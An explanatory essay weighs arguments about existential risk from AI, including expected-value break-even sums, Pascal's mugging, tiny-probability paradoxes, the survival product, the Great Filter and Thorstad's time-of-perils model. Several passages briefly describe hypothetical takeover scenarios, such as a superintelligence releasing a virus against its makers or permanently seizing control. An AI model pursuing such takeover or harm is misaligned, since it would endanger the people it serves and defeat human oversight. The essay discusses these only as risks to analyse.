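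Six doubtful premises can still leave a risk that isn't negligible. A claim with a 40% probability is fairly called doubtful, but if each of six premises has a 40% probability given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is about 0.4%, or one in 250. For that chance to be one in a million, the premises would need an average probability of about 10%. A critic who defends the one-in-a-million figure has to explain, for instance, why people who already have dangerous AI systems and strong reasons to use them would avoid a serious accident nine times out of ten.

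### The bar for taking a risk seriously

A risk of one in 250, or one in twenty, would be acceptable in many settings. The philosopher Huw Price thinks people who debate AI in public keep forgetting to ask what the risk is a risk of. He offers the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) as a slogan they could use as readily as "correlation is not causation". It means that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

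Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some leading AI researchers had warned of this danger, and Price argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to overrule them, least of all with the near-certainty that such high stakes demand.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals called O-rings had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. NASA officials objected to the delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk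 of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, surveyed NASA's engineers and found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions killed their crews, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Price admits that the comparison is too favorable to the people who worry about AI in one respect. Thiokol's engineers were predicting the failure of a part they had designed, which was about to fly, whereas nobody had designed a superintelligence in 2023. But the worry about AI concerns eight billion people, compared with the seven aboard the shuttle.

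Price uses commercial aviation as a benchmark for tolerable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that threatens the species. The comparison is inexact, because a flight takes a few hours and Carlsmith's estimate covers half a century. But even a one-in-ten-million risk of catastrophe every day from 2021 to 2070 would add up to only about 0.2%, a fifth of Carlsmith's most optimistic figure.

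Price also argues that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court errs in the opposite direction and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Anyone who dismisses a possible threat to eight billion people is in the position of a doctor sending home a patient with chest pain. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio similarly asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He thinks most of the reassuring arguments he has heard fall well short of that standard.

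This argument is right about giving the risk attention, which takes little effort. But the courtroom example should make people more careful about action, since courts demand strong proof because prison does serious harm. Bengio accepts that slowing AI down has drawbacks too, and is willing to wait a little longer for a cure for cancer.

### The break-even rule

Deciding on a particular measure takes a comparison between what it achieves and what it costs. The measure is worth taking, in terms of expected value, if

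reduction in probability × loss > cost of acting

The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as lives. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction in probability that breaks even.

About eight billion people are alive now. If a programme lowered the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%, it would avert 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion). Some writers on existential risk also count the quadrillions of people who might live over the next billion years. The 80 million excludes them, so someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist can still accept the figure.

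The figure of 80 million expected deaths is somewhat too high for Carlsmith's scenario. His premises end with humanity losing power, which many people might survive, and if the catastrophe came in 2060, many of today's eight billion people would already have died of other causes. If these two corrections removed three quarters of the total, 20 million expected deaths would remain.

Now suppose the programme costs $1 billion, and a health charity could use the same money to save lives at $5,000 each. (Both figures are invented.) The charity would save 200,000 people, which is one in 40,000, or 0.0025%, of the world's eight billion. The programme does as much good as the charity if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, from 5% to 4.9975%, and more if it lowers the risk further.

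The starting risk of 5% matters in practice, even though it doesn't appear in the rule. It limits how much any measure can achieve, since nobody can take a full percentage point off a risk of 0.1%. Many safety measures also probably remove a share of whatever risk there is. A measure that removes a thousandth of the risk saves 400,000 expected lives if the risk is 5%, but only 8,000 if it is 0.1%. The critics' doubts about the premises therefore make action proportionally less valuable, and at some point the charity becomes the better choice.

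### Pascal's mugging

Many people are suspicious, with reason, of multiplying a probability by an enormous loss. Doctorow, for example, complains that Bengio's argument is Pascal's wager again. The wager promises an infinite reward, but Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, showed that finite rewards can cause much the same trouble. He credits the name to Yudkowsky, who had described the problem on a blog two years earlier.

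In Bostrom's story, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come to his house the next day and give him ten times what is in it. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to two thousand times the contents. Pascal has ten livres on him, and he reasonably replies that a promise to bring 20,000 is much harder to believe than a promise to bring 100.

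So the mugger changes his story and says he has magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" that let him grant any finite number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. Given Pascal's probability, the expected value of the offer is 100 happy days. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

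If Pascal makes a mistake, it may be naming a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant. His earlier answer would have protected him if his trust had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has misjudged his own expected utilities, and they work out how far this would help him plan against future muggings.

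Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts the story to human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines, and will have to stop unless it gets another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy him a pint. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the claim about the pint one in a million if the plague is real, which makes one in a quadrillion for both. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, so he buys the pint because it saves ten lives in expectation.

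This argument depends almost entirely on counting future people. If Pascal counts only the eight billion alive today, the pint saves eight millionths of a life. The same £2 would do about sixty times as much good if given to a charity that saves a life for $5,000, so Pascal could refuse the stranger in good conscience. A calculation that leaves out distant generations is much harder to exploit in this way.

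### Can one simply ignore tiny probabilities?

An obvious defence against muggers is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a similar rule in a letter of 1714. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the rule as the lesson of cases like Bostrom's. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door".

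It is hard to say what counts as one possibility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. We could count this as a single outcome with a high probability, or as countless slightly different ways the ten years could go, each with a tiny probability. If we count the second way and ignore every possibility below the threshold, we may end up ignoring all of them and treating the offer as worthless.

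Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of how to count outcomes, but it makes the exact threshold far too important. If the threshold were one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of saving ten people would beat a 0.99-in-a-million chance of saving everyone on Earth.

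They think some such awkwardness is unavoidable, and use a story to show why. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again only 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and you die that night.

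There are three ways to respond to the story, and all are uncomfortable. On a "reckless" theory, every trade in the series is worth making, and Pascal should pay the mugger if the promise is large enough. On a "timid" theory, one of the trades should be refused, even though it offers a vastly larger reward for a slight drop in probability. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first. Timidity has a further problem if it rests on an upper limit to the value of good things. If enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies to bring the universe near that limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would hardly matter.

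Philosophers still disagree about whether tiny probabilities of huge value should count in our decisions. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks it better to let them count than to accept the consequences of refusing. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a choice between a malaria charity that will certainly save a thousand happy lives and research on a mythical substance that has one chance in a billion billion of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has a million times the expected value, but Barrett defends those who would give to the charity. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position that a rational person may lean either way but may not go to either extreme.

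Nobody has to settle this to decide whether a risk of a few per cent deserves attention. Five per cent is fifty trillion times the probability that Balfour's Pascal gives to the stranger's story. Even someone who ignores all chances below one in a thousand would have to take a five per cent risk into account. People fasten their seat belts against much less likely accidents. The break-even calculation also counts only the lives of people who already exist, so it requires no speculation about the next billion years.

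Bengio answers the charge of Pascal's wager in the same way. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put 5% on AI causing harm on the scale of extinction, a probability he thinks is too high for the comparison to fit. He adds that the losses need not be infinite, since AI could also do terrible but limited harm. The survey is three years old and records opinions, so it can't prove that the risk was 5%. A critic who can defend an estimate of one in a billion may fairly call the argument a Pascal's mugging, but then the disagreement is about the premises, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing to it.

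### Whether effort changes anything

Part of the objection still holds. As Thornley argues, one person's work may have only a minute chance of preventing the catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. Carlsmith's figure doesn't measure that chance, and he describes what people can and should do about the danger now as "a further question".

The worry about tiny probabilities is less serious for a large group. Suppose 100,000 researchers, engineers and officials together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each of them lowers it, on average, by one in ten million, which is 800 expected lives. If they all ignored probabilities smaller than one in a million, none of them would take part and the whole reduction would be lost. Voters are in a similar position, since their votes together decide an election even though a single vote hardly ever does. The average may still mislead someone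 thinking of joining, because the last thousand researchers may add much less than the first.

It is harder to know whether the group achieves anything. Anyone can make up a way in which an action might save the world, and there is usually another in which it does the opposite. In the second half of Balfour's dialogue, the stranger tells Pascal that even his choice of grocery shop might doom humanity, because on one of the two routes he could crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally silly story in which the calming blue décor of the shop on that route keeps a future statesman from a rash decision. Unlike these stories, the case for a safety programme needs good support, such as a test that catches dangerous behaviour before release or a rule that companies follow.

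Some well-meant efforts may also backfire. A law that slows only the careful companies, for example, could let careless ones overtake them. Suppose the $1 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. A change of that size is worth 800,000 lives, so the expected gain is 480,000 lives and the expected loss is 320,000. The net gain is 160,000, so the charity, which saves 200,000, is the better use of the money.

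Bengio's answer is mainly that waiting for certainty could mean starting too late, because laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to put in place and nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. He doesn't expect any single measure to be enough and recommends several layers of protection, since even a partial reduction in the risk is worth having. This is a good argument for starting early on measures that work, but it doesn't show which measures work. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 5% could still refuse to fund a particular programme because they thought it would change nothing, or that the same money would save more people from malaria.

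## The argument that a species must solve every hard safety problem to reach the cosmos

Another defence of the concern starts from the very distant future. Suppose humanity hopes to spread to other stars and last for millions of years. On the way it will invent many dangerous things, and it has to survive them all. The argument goes like this:

1. A lasting, spacefaring civilisation must survive every danger that its technology creates.
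2. Failing with one of them is enough to end it.
3. Superintelligence is one of these dangers.
4. So humanity has to solve the problem of superintelligence, even if other dangers are more likely or arrive sooner.

If this argument works, it answers critics who say that nuclear war or climate change comes first. A species that must solve every hard safety problem can't ignore superintelligence merely because other dangers come sooner, just as a student who must pass every exam to graduate can't skip the last one.

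Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, defends something close to the first two steps. He calls a species "galactic" if its technology would be noticeable from other stars. To become galactic, a species must survive several threats, and if it fails to survive any one of them, it loses its chance, probably for good. His list of self-inflicted threats includes the loss of topsoil, runaway warming and nuclear war, but not AI, and he thinks the number of threats matters more in the long run than their type. Someone who wants to single out superintelligence therefore has to defend the third step separately. The need to survive several threats also matters for people who worry only about AI, since humanity must survive nuclear war and pandemics too, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories*.

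### Sagan, the Great Filter and the vulnerable world

Much of this thinking goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined life on many planets discovering science and quickly acquiring the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations set limits on what they allow and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer tells a panel that if she could ask an alien civilisation only one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence.

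Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, begins his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with that scene. He imagines the same story on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, gets through industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then meets its "hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think. He doesn't consider disaster inevitable, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. But calling the challenge final assumes that no worse inventions will follow AI. If they do, a species that survives AI will still have to survive them.

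The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, drew a gloomier conclusion. The universe contains something like a billion trillion stars, and as far as we can see nobody has rebuilt any of them. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that colonises the visible universe, with humanity at the eighth. At least one step must be far harder than it looks, and Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter. It could be behind us or ahead. If life reached our stage easily, most of the filter must lie ahead, so finding alien fossils would probably be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are easy.

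Part of the filter may well be behind us. Hanson asks the reader to imagine picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. The easiest should take about half a minute and the hardest a hundred hours, so almost everyone fails. But when someone succeeds, the three hardest locks each take about 12 to 14 minutes, however hard they are. Several very hard steps in the history of life should therefore look evenly spaced to anyone looking back. The fossil record does show about five major changes at roughly equal intervals, though Hanson notes that environmental changes could explain some of the timing.

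In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that cities would not have lasted long if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. He hypothesises that the urn contains a black ball, and that humanity will draw it if invention continues, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance.

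Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, calls the dangerous discoveries "recipes for ruin". Such a recipe would be cheap and simple enough for a small group with ordinary education to follow, and would do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually, and sooner with the help of superintelligence. He admits that this is largely intuition, which physicists and chemists tend to share more than economists do.

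These writers support different parts of the argument. Hanson's filter could be a single step, and we may already have passed it. A single black ball from Bostrom's urn could be enough to destroy a civilization. Neither idea implies that we still face a long series of dangers, or that superintelligence is one of them.

### The survival product

Let r be the probability that a particular danger destroys civilisation, given that civilisation has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving that danger is 1 − r. By the product rule, the chance of surviving all n dangers is

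S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

With five dangers of 10% each, S is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If people eliminate one danger, S rises to about 66%.

In general, removing a danger with risk r takes the factor 1 − r out of the product, so survival rises from S to S/(1 − r). The gain is

S/(1 − r) − S = S × r/(1 − r)

If dangers are independent, removing one with probability r raises the overall chance of survival, S, by S × r/(1 − r). This gain grows with r, so removing the largest danger helps most. Suppose there are three dangers, of 30%, 10% and 2%. The overall chance of survival is about 62%. Removing the first danger would add 26 percentage points, the second 7 and the third 1. Even halving the 30% danger would add 13 points, nearly twice as much as removing the 10% danger.

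The need to survive every danger doesn't make superintelligence a higher priority than a danger that already exists. If nuclear war is a 30% danger and superintelligence a 2% one, the argument is mainly a reason to prevent nuclear war. Hanson named nuclear war and ecological collapse as the sort of scenario to take more seriously. A small danger may still deserve attention first if removing it takes far fewer resources, but then the case for working on it rests on that difference.

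Many present harms, such as fraud and discrimination, are very unlikely to end civilisation, so removing them adds almost nothing to S. Surveillance is a partial exception, because it could help make a tyranny permanent. But S measures only survival, and people have other good reasons to stop fraud and discrimination. Someone who ranked every problem by its effect on S would have to ignore most of what governments do.

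The formula also gives people who work on different dangers a reason to want each other to succeed. Removing a 10% danger raises the chance of survival by 6.6 percentage points if the other four dangers are also 10% each. If the other four are 50% each, it adds only 0.6 points, because something else will probably destroy civilisation anyway.

Removing one danger often affects others, but this argument assumes people can remove each one separately. Amodei thinks that taking time to make AI safe conflicts with keeping democracies ahead of dictatorships, and that the AI tools democracies build for their defence could be turned against their own citizens. Peacock borrows the term "progress trap" for an innovation that overcomes one threat and creates another. If two independent dangers each carry a 10% risk, the chance of surviving both is 81%. A measure that removes one but raises the other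 to 20% lowers that chance to 80%.

The word "solve" is also too strong for a danger that comes only once. A species that does nothing about a single 10% danger will probably survive it by luck. But if the same danger returns each century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 0.5%. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a civilisation has to keep its total risk to an average of about one in 14,000 per century, so it does have to solve every recurring danger almost completely.

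### When a problem has to be solved

Showing that a problem must be solved eventually doesn't show that it deserves money now. The Sun, for example, is slowly getting brighter, and in roughly a billion years the Earth will be too hot for life as we know it. A lasting civilisation must deal with this, but it doesn't need to start this decade.

How much to spend on safety this year depends on how soon the danger could arrive compared with how long a solution takes. If superintelligence is five years away and learning to control it takes ten, people have started too late. Amodei wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be one or two years away, but might take considerably longer. Nielsen says that if superintelligence didn't seem near, he would probably leave the dangers of science to later generations. The urgency comes from the second premise of the usual argument,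 that AI will surpass us soon, and the cosmos argument doesn't establish that premise.

It also matters whether people get a second attempt. In discussing evolution, Hanson distinguishes "discrete" steps, which must succeed within a short period or never, from trial-and-error steps, in which failing today hardly affects the chances of succeeding tomorrow. Dangers differ in much the same way. Engineers learned from reactor accidents, and even after a nuclear war the survivors might rebuild. If an AI permanently took control, people would get no second attempt, though they may first learn from weaker systems, as LeCun expects. How far those lessons carry over is a question about AI that we can't answer by reflecting on the fate of civilisations.

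A danger that allows no second attempt deserves work before it arrives, but that work need not always start with the most frightening technology. Nielsen observes that the danger of an invention depends partly on what people have already built. Intercontinental missiles would be less threatening if the world already had a good missile shield. Similarly, having vaccines and strong computer security in place first would make some AI disasters less likely.

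Another reason some people would put AI first is that a safe superintelligence could help with everything else. Amodei hopes to use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent many of the later problems. If that hope is sound, making AI safe lowers several of the other values of r, so the gain is larger than S × r/(1 − r). But this argument requires another uncertain premise, that people will be able to trust such a machine and will use it that way.

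### Dangers that may not be real

The third step of the argument states that superintelligence is one of the dangers. Someone who isn't sure of this should count the danger only by the chance that it is real. If q is that chance, and r is the chance of failing if it is real, the factor in the survival product is

1 − q × r

If a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and a species facing it would have a 50% chance of failure, it multiplies the species' chance of survival by 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A danger that is certainly real and has a 10% chance of failure lowers survival by the same amount. If the first danger has only a 1% chance of being real, the factor is 0.995, and removing the danger adds at most half a percentage point to the chance of survival.

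The value of q depends on the same uncertain premises, including whether machines will surpass people and whether they will pursue unintended goals. A critic who thinks these claims improbable will give q a low value. The cosmos argument doesn't show that this value is wrong, because it only covers what follows if the danger is real.

Without some such weighting, the argument would demand far too much, because a species would have to work on every hard safety problem, however speculative, including time travel. The essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists ten things that might destroy a galactic civilisation. One is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction expands at the speed of light. Another is time travel, since somebody might go back and prevent the civilisation from ever existing. The essay gives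 time travel a 10% chance of being possible and a 50% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if it is. These figures are guesses that multiply to 5%, and somebody would still have to use time travel that way.

A sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, accepts that this would be premature. It puts the probability that galaxy-ending dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day", and says that giving AI the right goals is the most practical thing to work on now. That order is sensible, because companies are building more capable AI every month, whereas nobody is developing time travel, for example. But it depends on judgements about probability and timing, which the cosmos argument seemed to make unnecessary.

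### Thorstad and the time of perils

On this argument, reaching the cosmos matters so much because an enormous future would follow. Thorstad (2022) showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the value of that future depends on what happens after the present danger. He used a simple model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and there is no more value after extinction.

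Let V be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, which are again worth V. So

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v + V, which works out at v/r. The programme is therefore worth

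f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because, when the risk is ten times higher, the same fractional cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is worth a tenth as much. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. If the programme instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century at a constant risk of 20%, and half a century at 2%.

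In this model humanity doesn't reach the cosmos in any lasting sense, because a species that faces a 20% risk every century will soon be extinct whatever it does about AI. Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is high can rescue the enormous value of preventing it by assuming that the time of perils ends. Suppose it lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to a much lower level for good. The programme is still worth up to f × v for its effect during the perilous centuries. It also gains

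f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (value of the safe future)

Here f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries. The table gives the total value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
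| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The programme is worth 1,600 times as much in the best case as in the worst. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares a short period of risk with a long one. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and could then expect a long life, you would do a great deal to survive Saturday. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die before it ended, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

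Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad asks how that would lower the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He argues that the largest countries each already have at least a twentieth of the world's people, so even if all countries acted as one, the largest would care at most about twenty times more than they do now. In a mathematical model by the economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

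Bostrom has suggested that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other dangers. Thorstad sets this possibility aside, saying that it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. If Bostrom is right, the century in which people build superintelligence could be the last very dangerous one, and getting superintelligence right would be worth far more than f × v.

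Others dispute the numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a commonly used extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. A lower constant risk makes each percentage point of risk reduction more valuable, but the value of a fractional cut is still f × v. A low constant risk is also hard to reconcile with the view that superintelligence makes this century unusually dangerous. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to measures whose effects vary in duration.

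The result is a problem for claims that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than anything else, but f × v can still be large. If v is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth ten years of life for everyone. Thorstad grants that some safety work may be worth its price for the benefit to people alive today. The break-even calculation in the previous section was based on that benefit.

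### Does settling space make people safer?

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring "for the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive". If he was right, settling space is also a way to survive the time of perils. Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars.

Settling several planets works well against disasters confined to one planet, such as an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption, or a nuclear war in which the warring planet doesn't attack the others. Suppose each of five worlds has a 10% chance of losing its whole population in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for the total risk. *High risk, low reward* argues that most of the remaining risk comes from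 dangers, such as engineered disease and misaligned AI, that could follow people to other planets. A small Martian colony, which would depend on Earth for supplies and software for a long time, probably wouldn't stop a machine able to take control of the whole Earth.

Distance might help once people live around many stars. The nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light years away, so colonists could have years of warning in which to prepare. But settling many stars is probably thousands of years off, far too late for a danger that may arrive this century.

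Settlement makes some dangers worse. If a single accident anywhere could destroy every world, each new colony is another place where it could happen. Suppose a million settled systems each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such an accident. The chance that at least one does in a given century is about 63%. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Ord making the same point with 100 billion systems, which would together face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. He thinks settlement lowers some risks and raises others. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* counts superintelligence among the dangers that grow with the number of colonies, because any colony might build a hostile one. If that is correct, a species has to solve the problem before it spreads, and then make sure every colony keeps to the solution.

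### Is AI the Great Filter?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) offers AI as a possible explanation for why we have detected no signals from other civilisations. He proposes that civilisations develop superintelligence well before they can live securely on several planets, and that nearly all of them are destroyed in between. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and start a nuclear war by accident. Later, a superintelligence might decide that its makers are a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

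Garrett estimates that a civilisation would then be detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Even with optimistic values for its other factors, which are very uncertain, the result is only one or two at a time, so our telescopes would be unlikely to find them. He concludes that humanity needs strict international regulation of AI and a greater effort to settle other planets.

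His estimate fits the silence, but so would any other cause of early death. The silence would also be expected if life hardly ever begins. The values of 100 to 200 years come from the assumption that AI destroys civilisations before they leave their home planet, so the silence can't be strong evidence for that assumption.

The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") makes a more specific objection, taken from a remark by Hanson. A superintelligence that replaced its makers would need energy and materials for its own purposes, and it could travel between stars more easily than living creatures, which need air and food. If AI had destroyed thousands of civilisations, we should see thousands of machine empires, or they should already have reached us. The post concludes that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should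 attribute it to AI that outlives its makers.

Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to exploring the galaxy, but suggests that the catastrophe may destroy both kinds of civilisation. That could happen in a nuclear war that destroyed the computers along with the people, but the superintelligence with the virus would survive. To explain the silence, the disaster would have to strike almost every civilisation before its machines could look after themselves. Peacock doubts that any known danger would do this so reliably.

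Readers of the post suggested other explanations for the empty sky. Machines might spread at almost the speed of light, so their victims would see them only shortly before they arrived. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a machine crossing the whole galaxy would arrive about a century after the light from its departure. Another reader answered that if this were common, most civilisations with an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe, before the machines took the available planets. Readers also suggested that an AI might have no goals that require leaving its solar system. That is possible for one AI, but it is a lot to assume of all of them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out at least some quiet probes, for example to preserve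 its knowledge. Such probes could be hard to detect, so there may be some in a sky that looks empty.

The objection to Garrett is good, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Perhaps only one planet in a trillion trillion ever produces a species that can build computers, in which case we see no machine empires because nobody else has got far enough to create one. Before such a species built superintelligence, its astronomers would see an empty sky whether its chance of surviving was one in ten or nine in ten.

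## The view that nobody can give a usable probability

Carlsmith's answer ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on the numbers he assigned to his six premises. Some people conclude from ranges like this that governments should ignore all such estimates, including the low ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments using a probability of extinction to justify limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models. They accept forecasting as research and companies' private use of forecasts. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence.

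### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases. An insurer knows how often similar drivers in the same city have crashed, and choosing a different comparison group might change its estimate by a fifth. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these involved a machine that might escape its makers' control.

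A reliable theory can also produce a probability. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Similarly, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate from these how often a catastrophic one will happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

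That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster with a good record can sometimes earn trust without explaining their reasoning, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Forecasters can also have a good record even if they greatly overstate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast separate sets of ordinary events, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them is better on a common scoring rule.

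That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecast the same events, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about a thousand forecasts would be enough. The objection still holds after this correction, because nobody has a thousand past events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Officials may then misread these estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

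### How far the estimates differ

The disagreement is wide. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks to work out why they disagreed.

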